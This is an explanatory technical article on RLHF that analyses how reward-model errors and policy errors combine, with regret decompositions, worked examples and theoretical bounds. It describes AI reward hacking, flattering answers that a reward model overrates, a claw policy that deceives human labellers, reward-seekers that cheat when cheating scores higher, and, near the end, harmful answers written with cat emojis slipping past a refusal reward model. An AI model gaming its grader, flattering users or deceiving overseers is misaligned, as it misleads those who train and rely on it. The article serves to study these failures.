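# How the errors of a reward model combine with those of the policy trained on it

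## Two learning steps between human judgement and a trained policy

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The part being trained is the *policy*, a rule that picks an action for each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the prompt and the action is a whole response. Games come with their own scores, but nobody has a formula for a good summary or a considerate reply, so developers train a second network, the *reward model*, on human judgements of behaviour and use its scores to train the policy. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first ChatGPT. It involves two rounds of learning between human judgement and the finished system's behaviour. Each round fits a network to a limited set of examples and can go wrong on cases outside that set.

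### Why people do not score every attempt

Training uses two learning steps mainly because of the cost of human judgement. The policies in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone could pay people to watch. Contractors instead compared pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, from Atari games and simulated robots, and took three to five seconds to choose the better clip. A network fitted to these choices supplied the reward for everything else, so people judged less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

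*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) set out a research programme based on these two steps, in which the reward model learns what to achieve and the policy learns how to achieve it. The programme assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. If the second assumption holds, people can train a policy to do things they could not do themselves. The first assumption is riskier, because the reward model has to generalise from a small sample of judgements to everything the policy might try.

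### Step one: from comparisons to a score

In the standard recipe for language models, a person sees a prompt $x$ and two responses, and marks the better one. The reward model is usually itself a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for response $y$. To connect numbers with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

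$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers the first response. If the first scores 2 and the second scores 1, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%.

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first response and 1.31 if they chose the second, so surprising choices change the network more. People also make mistakes at a steady rate, however obvious the answer, and the formula doesn't account for this. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the human answered at random.

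The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A score of 7 therefore has meaning only in comparison with other scores on the same prompt. For example, a response that scored 7 should be preferred to one that scored 5.

### Step two: from scores to behaviour

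Now the policy practises. It receives a prompt, produces a response and gets the reward model's score, and the algorithm shifts its probabilities towards responses that scored well. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, step one used about 33,000 prompts and step two 31,000, by Lambert's account. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

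where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model from which training started. The first term is the average reward-model score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty on *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. To compute it, one takes responses from the policy, asks how many times more probable each has become than it was at the start, and averages the logarithms. A response that is now ten times as probable contributes 2.3 to that average; with $\beta$ at 0.1, it costs 0.23 points of reward.

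The penalty is used because training might ruin abilities the starting model already has, and because the score is only a proxy for what people want. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the starting model, while a small one lets it change more to increase the reward. If $\beta$ is too small, the result is *overoptimization*, in which further training raises the reward model's score while the quality that people care about stalls or falls.

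### Three objects and two gaps

Anyone deciding whether to trust the result needs to distinguish the *intended reward*, $R(x,y)$, the reward model's score, $r(x,y)$, and the policy, $\pi$. The intended reward is the score a response would get from the judgement the designers meant to capture. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers often substitute a "gold" reward model, usually a larger or better-trained one, and treat its scores as true.

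The *reward-model gap* is the difference $R(x,y) - r(x,y)$ for a given response to a given prompt, once both scores are on a common scale. It has two sources. The network may depart from the judgements people would have given. For example, language models often produce text that a learned reward function scores very highly and human raters score badly. The network may also reproduce people's judgements faithfully when those judgements are mistaken. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy that was trained from human feedback to grab a ball with a claw. It instead learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, and the human supervisors rewarded it because this looked like a grasp.

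The *policy gap* is measured in the reward model's own currency. It is the score of the behaviour that the reward model rates highest, minus the average score of what the policy does:

$$\max_{y'} r(x,y') - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Some of this gap is deliberate, since the KL penalty keeps the policy from reaching the top-scoring response. The rest comes from incomplete training or from the policy learning something other than what the reward model scores.

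*Regret* is the measure that finally matters. It is the same expression with $R$ in place of $r$, and it measures how much intended reward the policy loses compared with the best possible policy. Suppose a user asks for the safe dose of a medicine, and only two answers are possible. A careful, correct answer has intended reward 3 and score 2, while a confident, wrong one has intended reward 0 and score 4. A policy that always gives the wrong answer has a regret of 3, even though its policy gap is zero because it gets the highest possible score.

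### What can happen in a new situation

Both networks eventually encounter situations or behaviour that differ from those they were trained on, a problem called *distribution shift*. For the policy, this happens mostly in deployment. For the reward model, it starts during step two, because training the policy keeps changing the responses the reward model must score. Leike and colleagues considered the shift more severe for the reward model, partly because developers can sometimes repair a policy with further training as long as the reward model is intact.

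A policy that remains competent after such a shift can do one of three things. It may follow the reward model's judgements where those are sound. It may exploit the reward model's errors, which is a form of *reward hacking*, getting a high score through a flaw in the reward instead of by doing the intended task. Or it may pursue a different goal that went together with high scores in training but no longer does, which is called *goal misgeneralization*. Researchers have since built working examples of goal misgeneralization. The essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* sorts outcomes similarly and adds incompetence as a fourth possibility.

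| In the new situation, the policy | Reward model's score | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| follows sound judgements | high | high |
| exploits an error | high | low |
| competently pursues something else | low | usually low |
| fails through incompetence | low | low |

The reward model's score alone cannot distinguish the first two rows. An independent judgement can, but it cannot distinguish the last two, so someone has to examine the behaviour to see whether it is good at anything.

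The difference between the last two rows matters when choosing a remedy. Ngo and colleagues consider a policy that plans ahead using a learned model of how the world responds to its actions. Improving that model would make the policy more competent, but if the policy also rates its plans by the wrong goal, it would pursue that goal more effectively.

The table does not show why a policy behaves as it does. A *grader* is any automated process that scores a policy's output, and a *reward-seeker* is a policy that aims at whatever it believes its grader will score highly. A reward-seeker does the task properly or cheats, depending on which it expects to score higher. On prompts where honest work scores best, evaluators cannot use scores to tell a reward-seeker from a policy that has adopted the intended goal.

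### Why "outer" and "inner" alignment fit a reward model badly

Writers on AI safety usually divide these failures into outer and inner. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced these terms. Outer alignment is the problem of making the training objective match what the programmers intend. Inner alignment is the problem of making the trained network's own objective match the training objective. As the paper defines it, this second problem arises only when the network itself searches for options that score well on an objective of its own. Later writers use "inner" more loosely for any policy that competently pursues the wrong goal.

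Their thought experiment uses a hand-written reward. An agent learns to run mazes in which every door is red, and it earns 1 point for reaching a door. In those mazes, reaching a door and reaching something red are equivalent. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a door or to the red objects. If it goes to the red objects, the failure is inner, because the reward was right and the policy generalized wrongly.

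Suppose a reward model fitted to people's judgements of runs through the same mazes replaces the hand-written rule. The people approved of runs that headed for doors, but the reward model may have learned to give high scores for red things. A policy that heads for red objects in the new maze then scores highly, and by the usual definitions this is an outer failure, because the training signal was wrong. Yet the reward model has made the same mistake the policy made before. It learned to favour colour because nothing in its examples separated colour from doors. The reward model is part of the training signal, but it is also a trained network that can misgeneralize like any other.

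*Outer vs inner misalignment* raises a second difficulty, which applies to rewards in general. To call a failure inner, one has to say what the original reward would have been in the new situation, and when that situation is very different, there may be several reasonable answers, even for human evaluators. A reward model always returns a number there, but it is unclear whether that number reflects the designers' intention at all. The essay proposes classifying failures by cause instead, by asking how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. This works better in clear cases, but with a reward model one still has to ask why the rewards were wrong.

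The two gaps avoid most of this trouble because each is a difference between scores, regardless of its cause. They also differ from outer and inner misalignment. The policy gap is broader than inner misalignment because it also includes the errors of a policy that explored too little or stopped training too soon. Leike and colleagues listed similar causes under a related term, the "reward-result gap", which compares the reward model with the reward function the policy seems to be optimizing.

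### Which graders are learned

Human preferences are now only one source of reward. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it updates the models in ChatGPT by fine-tuning on model answers, then using reinforcement learning with reward signals "from a variety of sources". *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) names three kinds of reward: human feedback, verifiable rewards and rubrics.

Verifiable rewards involve no learned grader. A program runs unit tests on the policy's code, or checks its answer to a mathematics problem against a known solution. These checks are exact, but *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) observes that they require a ground truth. They can also be wrong, because code can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. A policy can exploit that flaw, so reward hacking does not require a reward model. Much recent work on reward hacking uses passing tests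 as the reward, so it provides no evidence about how a network trained on human judgements generalizes.

Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a checkable answer. A rubric breaks quality into explicit criteria, a language model judges the response on each, and a formula combines the verdicts into one reward. The criteria are readable, but the judge is still a trained network, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* notes that the reward depends strongly on the judge's quality. Most developers of such systems use a large general-purpose model as the judge. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a small classifier on top of a frozen language model, which needs less compute. The classifier is trained on another model's verdicts, so it is a full reward model that learns from AI judgements instead of human ones.

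Many systems mix graders. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports one experiment in which combining rubrics for open-ended questions with checks for closed ones worked better than using either alone. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how an environment will respond to an agent. A language-model judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and for part of the data a program marks the prediction right or wrong. The developers mix the judge's scores with the program's results at a ratio of nine to one, and describe the program's small share as an anchor against reward hacking. They show the judge only the prediction, so that self-praise in the policy's reasoning cannot raise the score.

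Preference-trained reward models are still in use, but no longer everywhere. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used them alongside verifiable rewards in the last training stage of its R1 model, according to Lambert, but dropped them in its next major generation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes rule-based checks and test cases for easily verified tasks, and a "generative reward model" that uses rubrics to evaluate the policy's work on other tasks. The same network serves as grader and policy, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and its answering together. The developers credit this with "highly robust scoring" from few human annotations. Because the network is shared, an update made to improve the answers can also change how they are scored, so errors in the answers and errors in the scoring may not stay separate.

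## How the two gaps add up, cancel or multiply

A policy's regret is exactly the sum of three terms. Two come from the reward-model gap, and the third is close to the policy gap. The terms can differ in sign, so the two errors sometimes add up and sometimes cancel completely, leaving a policy that behaves perfectly.

### An exact accounting of regret

Let $V_R(\pi)$ be the average intended reward of a policy's responses over all the prompts it meets, and let $V_r(\pi)$ be the average score that the reward model gives those same responses. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy by intended reward, the regret of the trained policy $\pi$ is $V_R(\pi^*) - V_R(\pi)$. Adding and subtracting both policies' reward-model scores gives

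$$\underbrace{V_R(\pi^*) - V_r(\pi^*)}_{\text{undervaluation}} \;+\; \underbrace{V_r(\pi^*) - V_r(\pi)}_{\text{shortfall}} \;+\; \underbrace{V_r(\pi) - V_R(\pi)}_{\text{overvaluation}}$$

*Undervaluation* is how far the reward model's score for the best policy falls below that policy's true value. *Shortfall* is how far the reward model's score for the trained policy falls below its score for the best policy. *Overvaluation* is how far the reward model's score for the trained policy exceeds that policy's true value. Any of the three can be negative. The identity holds for every policy and every reward model, and proofs about RLHF often start from it, including one in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024).

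Undervaluation and overvaluation are both averages of the reward-model gap, $R - r$. Undervaluation is the average over the best policy's responses, and overvaluation is the average over the trained policy's responses with the sign flipped. If the reward model underrates every response by the same amount, the two cancel and it does no harm. It does harm when its errors favor the trained policy's responses over the best policy's.

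Shortfall is calculated in the same way as the policy gap, but starting from the best policy's score instead of the highest score available. It is negative when the reward model scores a policy higher than it scores the best policy.

### Three policies under one reward model

Suppose 80% of the prompts a chatbot receives are of a familiar kind and 20% are new. It can give a sound answer, flatter the user or go off-task.

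| | Sound | Flattering | Off-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reward | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Score on familiar prompts | 0.9 | 0.3 | (does not arise) |
| Score on new prompts | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The reward model ranks answers correctly on familiar prompts but gives flattering answers higher scores on new ones. All three policies below give sound answers on familiar prompts, so they differ only on the new prompts, which make up 20% of the total.

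| Policy | On new prompts | Undervaluation | Shortfall | Overvaluation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | flatters | 0.18 | −0.06 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| B | answers soundly | 0.18 | 0 | −0.18 | 0 |
| C | goes off-task | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

The best policy answers soundly everywhere. Its intended reward is 1 and its average score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, so the reward model undervalues it by 0.18. Policy A scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.88, which is 0.06 higher than the best policy. Its intended reward is 0.80, so the reward model overvalues it by 0.08.

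Policy B shows the gaps cancelling. The reward model is wrong about new prompts, and B fails to learn to maximize the reward model's score on them. B scores 0.82 where a policy could score 0.88, so its policy gap is 0.06, yet its regret is zero. B might have kept giving the sound answers it learned to give on familiar prompts, or the KL penalty might have held it near a starting model that already answered well. This success is fragile, because training B for longer on the new prompts would raise its score by turning it into A.

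For policy C every term is positive, so the errors add up, but the terms don't identify what caused the regret. Undervaluation and overvaluation account for 0.34 of it, yet the reward model correctly ranked off-task answers last, and a policy that followed it would not have given them. If someone corrected every score and left C unchanged, these two terms would drop to zero, shortfall would rise to 0.40, and the user would notice no difference. To find the cause of the loss, one has to change something and retrain.

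Policy A is ambiguous in a different way. It may have fully adopted the reward model's standards, including the mistaken preference for flattery, or it may look for answers that the reward model overrates. The scores, the three terms and the regret are the same in both cases.

The individual entries also depend on the arbitrary zero point of the reward model's scale. If a developer added 0.1 to every score, undervaluation would fall to 0.08 and overvaluation would rise by 0.1 for each policy. Only their sum would stay the same, at 0.26 for A, 0 for B and 0.34 for C.

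An evaluator can estimate overvaluation by sampling the policy's responses and asking trusted judges to score them on the reward model's scale. Undervaluation is harder to estimate because nobody has the best policy's responses. The algebra still holds if the evaluator replaces $\pi^*$ with another policy, such as that of experts who write their own answers. The result is then the loss relative to those experts, which may be smaller than the true regret.

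### A reliability formula for two-way choices

There is a simpler model for situations with one right and one wrong option. Say the reward model prefers the right option with probability $p$, and the policy does what the reward model prefers with probability $q$. The policy acts rightly if the reward model is right and the policy follows it, or if the reward model is wrong and the policy departs from it. If the two events are independent, the probability of acting rightly is

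$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

With both at 0.9, this is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The second term, 0.01, is the cancellation that helped policy B. It is smaller when there are more than two options, because a policy that departs from a wrong recommendation may pick another wrong option. With five options and random departures, it falls to 0.0025.

The formula can also be written as $\tfrac{1}{2} + 2(p-\tfrac{1}{2})(q-\tfrac{1}{2})$, which multiplies the amounts by which $p$ and $q$ exceed one half. If the reward model is right half the time, the policy is too, however closely it follows the reward model. If the reward model is right less than half the time, following it more closely makes the policy less accurate. With $p$ at 0.4, a policy that follows the reward model 90% of the time is right in 42% of cases, and one that always follows it is right in 40%.

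Errors also build up over a sequence. If a task needs ten such choices and each is independent of the others, the chance of getting all ten right is $0.82^{10}$, or about 0.14. For a policy that followed the same reward model perfectly, it would be 0.35. If mistakes instead cluster, so that a given task goes either entirely well or entirely badly, the first policy's chance could be as high as 0.82. Per-choice accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how often long tasks succeed.

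The more serious assumption is that the reward model's mistakes and the policy's departures from it are independent. The three-policy example violates this assumption. In the choice between sound and flattering answers, the reward model is right on 80% of prompts and policy B follows it on 80%, so the formula predicts that B is right 68% of the time. But B is always right, because it departs from the reward model exactly where the reward model is wrong. The dependence helps B here, but training usually creates dependence that hurts the policy.

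### Training selects the responses that the reward model overrates

An algorithm that searches for high-scoring responses finds both good responses and ones the reward model overrates, so the responses it finds tend to be worse than their scores suggest. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that, in general, the policy that maximizes a model's predictions can have a predicted value far above its true value, even if the model is highly accurate on its training data.

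A formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the size of the effect in a simple case. A system proposes $K$ changes to itself, measures the gain from each on fresh data and keeps the one that looks best. On average the measured gain exceeds the true gain by

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the measured gains, $h^2$ is the share of the measured differences that is real, and $\kappa_K$ is how many standard deviations the best of $K$ measurements lies above their mean. The overstatement grows with the number of candidates. If half the measured difference is real and the measurements follow a normal distribution, the measured gain of the best of 10 candidates is too high by about 0.77 standard deviations, and that of the best of 100 by about 1.25.

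The same paper gives a starker example with a single candidate change, which does harm of size $e$. The measurement of its value has a random error with mean zero and standard deviation $e$. But if the system accepts the change only when it looks like an improvement, the accepted measurements overstate its value by about 1.53$e$ on average.

A reward model's errors are worse than this kind of noise in one respect, because the same response gets the same score every time. Repeated scoring therefore does not average the error away, and the policy can learn to keep producing the overrated response. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example of such a persistent error, in which the fitted model cannot represent the truth exactly and stays wrong in a small region of the inputs however much data it sees. The model's average error is very low, but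 the optimizer selects inputs from that region, so the predicted improvement can exceed the real one by any amount. More dimensions leave more room for such regions, which matters for reward models because the space of possible text is enormous.

A small example shows how much then depends on the KL penalty. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes three responses whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The starting model produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% a spurious feature that favours the rare response. If the feature is 1 for the rare response and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Among the starting model's outputs, reward still tends to rise with acceptability, so an ordinary accuracy check would look reassuring.

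The policy with the best balance of reward and KL penalty is found by multiplying each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling. With $\beta$ at 0.1, average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.82, mainly because probability shifts away from the mediocre second response, and the rare response's probability rises to 9%. With the same reward model and $\beta$ at 0.02, the rare response's probability reaches 86% and average acceptability falls to 0.47, well below the starting 0.74.

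In the reliability formula, this selection lowers $p$. Developers might measure 0.9 on pairs of responses from the starting model, but $p$ should be the reward model's accuracy on the choices the trained policy faces. If that were 0.6, and the policy still followed the reward model 90% of the time, the policy would be right in 58% of cases and would get ten independent choices all right about 0.4% of the time.

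The two models may also share a pretrained base, which makes the policy less likely to depart from the reward model when the reward model is wrong. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models carry over biases from the language model they are built on, even when the preference data is identical. A policy that starts from the same base may already lean towards the responses that its reward model wrongly favours. However, *One Bias After Another* (2026) cites earlier work in which RLHF performed better when the two models had a common base, and suggests that sensitivity to a familiar style may be part of the reason. A shared base could therefore improve average results while removing a source of independent correction. Neither paper compares the two effects.

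### What bounds on the whole pipeline prove

Researchers have recently tried to replace the independence assumption with guarantees. A typical theorem gives an upper bound on regret that holds with high probability and shrinks as data accumulate. Most of these theorems bound only one or two terms of the identity and remove the rest by assumption.

Proofs usually assume that training finds the policy with the highest possible score. Shortfall is then zero or negative, so a proof can ignore it and treat undervaluation plus overvaluation as an upper limit on regret. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* takes this step. For policy A, the sum is 0.26 and the actual regret is 0.20, so the limit holds. Policy C violates the assumption because it does not reach the highest possible score, and its regret of 0.40 exceeds its sum of 0.34.

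Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that the policy exactly maximizes the learned reward. They bound the distance between the reward model's fitted parameters and the true ones, and show that regret is at most a constant times that distance. Their bound goes to zero as the number of comparisons grows, even for nonlinear reward models, where an earlier bound levelled off above zero. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, which compares RLHF with training directly on preferences, also assumes that an oracle solves the optimization exactly.

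The result needs two further conditions. First, some setting of the network's parameters must reproduce the true reward exactly, and Chen and colleagues leave open what happens otherwise. Second, the comparisons must carry information about every direction in which the parameters can vary. Formally, the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the data must be above zero. Each comparison contributes information about one direction, so the condition fails whenever the reward model has more adjustable parameters than there are comparisons. One of the preference datasets that Christian and colleagues used has about 77,000 comparisons, while even small language models have a billion parameters or more. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a reward model of that size trained on that dataset, unless developers freeze nearly all of its parameters.

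The accompanying experiment is small enough to avoid this problem. Chen and colleagues fitted an 84-parameter reward model to comparisons generated from the built-in reward of a simulated running robot. With 100 samples, the reward model matched 73% of the preferences in the full dataset. Adding 50 random samples raised this to 77%, while adding 50 chosen by their method raised it to 96%. A policy trained on this last model came closer to the performance of one trained on the true reward. This is good evidence that the choice of comparisons matters, at least for a tiny reward model whose labels come from a known formula.

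In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe RLHF as an encoder followed by a decoder. The reward model encodes the preference data, and reinforcement learning decodes the reward model into behaviour. The paper proves that the policy's responses approach those of an idealized human as the amount of preference data grows. The proof requires the reward model's uncertainty about every pair of responses to fall to zero and reinforcement learning to find an exact optimum. It also considers only a single fixed prompt, so it does not cover new kinds of prompt.

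In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a complementary result. They object that treating policy training as exact leaves out reinforcement learning itself, and they call their own framework "end-to-end". But they assume that the true reward is available for every response, so undervaluation and overvaluation are zero by definition and the theorem concerns only shortfall. It bounds how much a policy loses by training on $n$ prompts instead of all possible ones.

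The bound on that loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many prompts halve it. The result requires that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, that the policy has a matching mathematical form, and that the features of the training prompts eventually cover nearly all those the policy will meet. For realistic training algorithms, the bound has an extra term that depends on the number of steps $T$. This term shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$ for gradient ascent on all the prompts at once and as $T^{-1/8}$ for the version that uses one prompt at a time, which needs less computation per step. Making it as small as the other term takes $n^2$ steps with the first method and $n^4$ with the second, or 100 million and $10^{16}$ steps for 10,000 prompts. Real training may converge far sooner, but the proof does not guarantee it. Li and colleagues warn that relying on their bounds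 in safety-critical uses, without allowing for a misspecified reward, could lead people to underestimate alignment errors.

The bound that speaks most directly to overvaluation is by Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. They let the reward model learn from one distribution of prompts and responses and meet another once the policy has changed. With rewards between 0 and 1, they show that

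$$|V_r(\pi) - V_R(\pi)| \;\le\; C(\pi)\,\sqrt{L}$$

$L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution. $C(\pi)$ is a coverage coefficient, which equals 1 when the policy's responses follow that same distribution and grows as they move away from it. Here the reward model's typical training error is multiplied by a measure of how far the policy has moved from that distribution.

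The coefficient $C$ is the root mean square, over the training data, of the ratio between how often the policy produces a response and how often the data contain it. Suppose a policy gives only responses of a kind that made up 1% of the reward model's data, in the same proportions as in the data. The ratio is 100 for that 1% and zero elsewhere, so $C$ is 10. A root-mean-square error of 0.05 in training then allows an overvaluation of up to 0.5. The policy's overvaluation reaches this limit if the reward model overrates that 1% by 0.5 and is perfect on everything else, because its root-mean-square error is then 0.05.

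Tang and colleagues also show that $C$ is at most the product of two factors, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in responses. If new prompts make up 20% of use but 2% of the preference data, the prompt factor is about 1.6. If the preference data contain none of these prompts, the prompt factor is infinite and there is no guarantee.

The bound loosens quickly as the KL divergence grows, even without new prompts. If the reward model was trained on the starting model's responses, $C$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, by a standard inequality between measures of divergence. At a KL divergence of 10, $C$ is at least 148, and the bound exceeds the whole range of possible rewards unless the reward model's root-mean-square error is below 0.007. That error can't be measured from a preference dataset, because it is defined relative to the true reward and the data contain only comparisons.

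The full theorem of Tang and colleagues covers the objective that developers actually measure, so it adds error from the finite number of prompts and responses sampled and from clipping, the common practice of capping extreme values of the KL penalty to keep training stable. With 10,000 prompts, four responses to each, $\beta$ at 0.1 and a cap of 5, the sampling error is about 0.04 at 95% confidence. More prompts reduce this error further but not the error from the reward model, so a precise measurement can still be inaccurate. The theorem also compares only one policy's measured value with its true value and doesn't cover how much better another policy could have been.

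Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, come closer to a guarantee on all three terms. They learn the reward from comparisons and analyse a specific training algorithm instead of assuming a perfect one. During training, the algorithm generates some responses by continuing partial ones from the existing data, which is easy with text. They prove that the policy will do about as well as any policy that the data cover. The data would cover Policy B's sound answers only if they included such answers to such prompts. The guarantee is therefore weakest on tasks for which nobody has yet written a good response, which are the tasks where people most want one.

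In the work of Chen, Qiu, Chang and their colleagues, the "true" reward is whatever generated the human labels, apart from random noise. If labellers systematically approve of a claw that only seems to hold a ball, that approval counts as correct in these theorems. A policy that learned to deceive the labellers could then satisfy the bound.

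## What a low reward-model test error guarantees

Developers usually judge a trained network by its error on unseen test data. A low test error predicts a low error later, provided the later cases come from the same distribution. For a reward model, the distribution shift during policy training breaks that condition. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) work out when a low test error still guarantees a good policy. They call it an *error-regret mismatch* when a reward model has a low error on its data but the policy that maximises its scores has a large regret. They prove that a low enough error always rules out this mismatch, but that for any fixed error level, some realistic data distributions allow it.

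### Safe and unsafe data

The theorems cover tasks with many steps. In each situation, or *state*, the policy chooses an action, collects a reward and moves to another state. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A chatbot that answers a single prompt is the one-step case. If $V_R(\pi)$ now stands for a policy's average discounted total of intended reward, the paper rescales regret to

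$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi'} V_R(\pi') - V_R(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'} V_R(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} V_R(\pi')}$$

so that the best policy has a regret of 0 and the worst has a regret of 1. The reward model's error is its average distance from the intended reward, as a share of the range between the highest and lowest intended rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{|r(s,a) - R(s,a)|}{\mathrm{range}\,R}\right]$$

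Here $D$ is the distribution of state-action pairs in the reward model's data. An error of 0.01 means the scores are off by 1% of the range on average.

Let $\epsilon$ be a tolerable error and $L$ a tolerable regret. The distribution $D$ is *safe* if, for every reward model with an error of at most $\epsilon$ on $D$, every policy that is optimal for that reward model has regret below $L$. One reward model that violates this condition makes $D$ *unsafe*, even if no real training run would produce it.

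Developers who train on comparisons measure error differently, for example by how well the reward model predicts people's choices. Fluri and colleagues show that their own error measure puts an upper limit on many common training losses. A reward model with low error by their measure therefore also has low training loss, so their negative results apply to those losses too.

### How small the error has to be

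The positive theorem requires only that every state-action pair has some chance of appearing in the data. For any $L$ above zero, there is then an $\epsilon$ small enough to make the distribution safe. The test error is an average over the data, so if it is at most $\epsilon$, the score of a pair that makes up a share $D(s,a)$ of the data can be wrong by at most $\epsilon / D(s,a)$ of the range. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, every score approaches the intended reward, until no bad policy can score highest.

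The same reasoning shows why the rarest pair sets the standard, since its score has the most room to be wrong. The paper proves that $D$ is safe whenever

$$\epsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{range}\,V_R}{\mathrm{range}\,R} \cdot \min_{(s,a)} D(s,a) \cdot L$$

where $\mathrm{range}\,V_R$ is the difference in value between the best and worst policies. That difference cannot exceed $\mathrm{range}\,R/(1-\gamma)$, so in the most favourable case the factors involving $\gamma$ and the two ranges multiply to 1 and only the $\sqrt{2}$ remains. Suppose this is so, the rarest pair makes up one in a million of the data, and the developer will accept a regret of up to 0.1. The error must then be below $0.1 \times 10^{-6} / \sqrt{2}$, or about 7 in 100 million.

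At that level, the score of the rarest pair can be wrong by at most 7% of the range. Checking this by random sampling requires a test set of about 3 million samples for a 95% chance of including that pair at least once.

Long tasks can make the requirement much stricter. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the best and worst policies differ only by the full range of reward on one early step. The factor that was 1 is now 0.01, and the error must be below 7 in 10 billion. The requirement is even stricter for text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models produce, allows about $10^{470}$ different responses of 100 tokens. The rarest must have a probability of $10^{-470}$ or less, so the theorem requires an error too small for any test to confirm.

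A better proof could not raise the general limit much. Fluri and colleagues show that their bound is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so in the one-in-a-million case the limit could rise to at most 10 in 100 million.

### Why a fixed error level leaves room for disaster

In practice, a developer stops training the reward model at some error level $\epsilon$. The negative result gives a condition under which that level is too high. The data distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least $L$ and the state-action pairs it visits make up a share of the data smaller than $\epsilon$.

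The proof builds a misleading reward model that matches the intended reward except on the pairs that the bad policy visits. It gives all of those pairs the highest reward that occurs anywhere in the task, so the bad policy collects the maximum at every step and no policy can score higher. The scores are wrong on a share of the data below $\epsilon$, and by no more than the full range, so the average error is also below $\epsilon$. None of the false scores has to exceed the highest genuine reward.

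Lukas Fluri illustrates this in his summary of the paper with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests, such as a request for instructions to build a bomb. The reward model learns from examples to score refusals highly and harmful answers poorly. But a harmful answer can be written in many styles, such as in different languages or with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some styles will hardly appear in the data.

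An ordinary test can miss a reward-model error that leads to a harmful policy. Suppose a refusal is worth 1 and a harmful answer 0, and harmful answers with cat emojis make up one in 10,000 examples in the data. A reward model scores everything correctly except these answers, to which it gives 1.1. Its average error is only 0.00011, yet the policy that maximises its scores gives a harmful answer with cat emojis to every dangerous request and has a regret of 1. A random test set of 5,000 examples has a 61% chance of containing no such answer.

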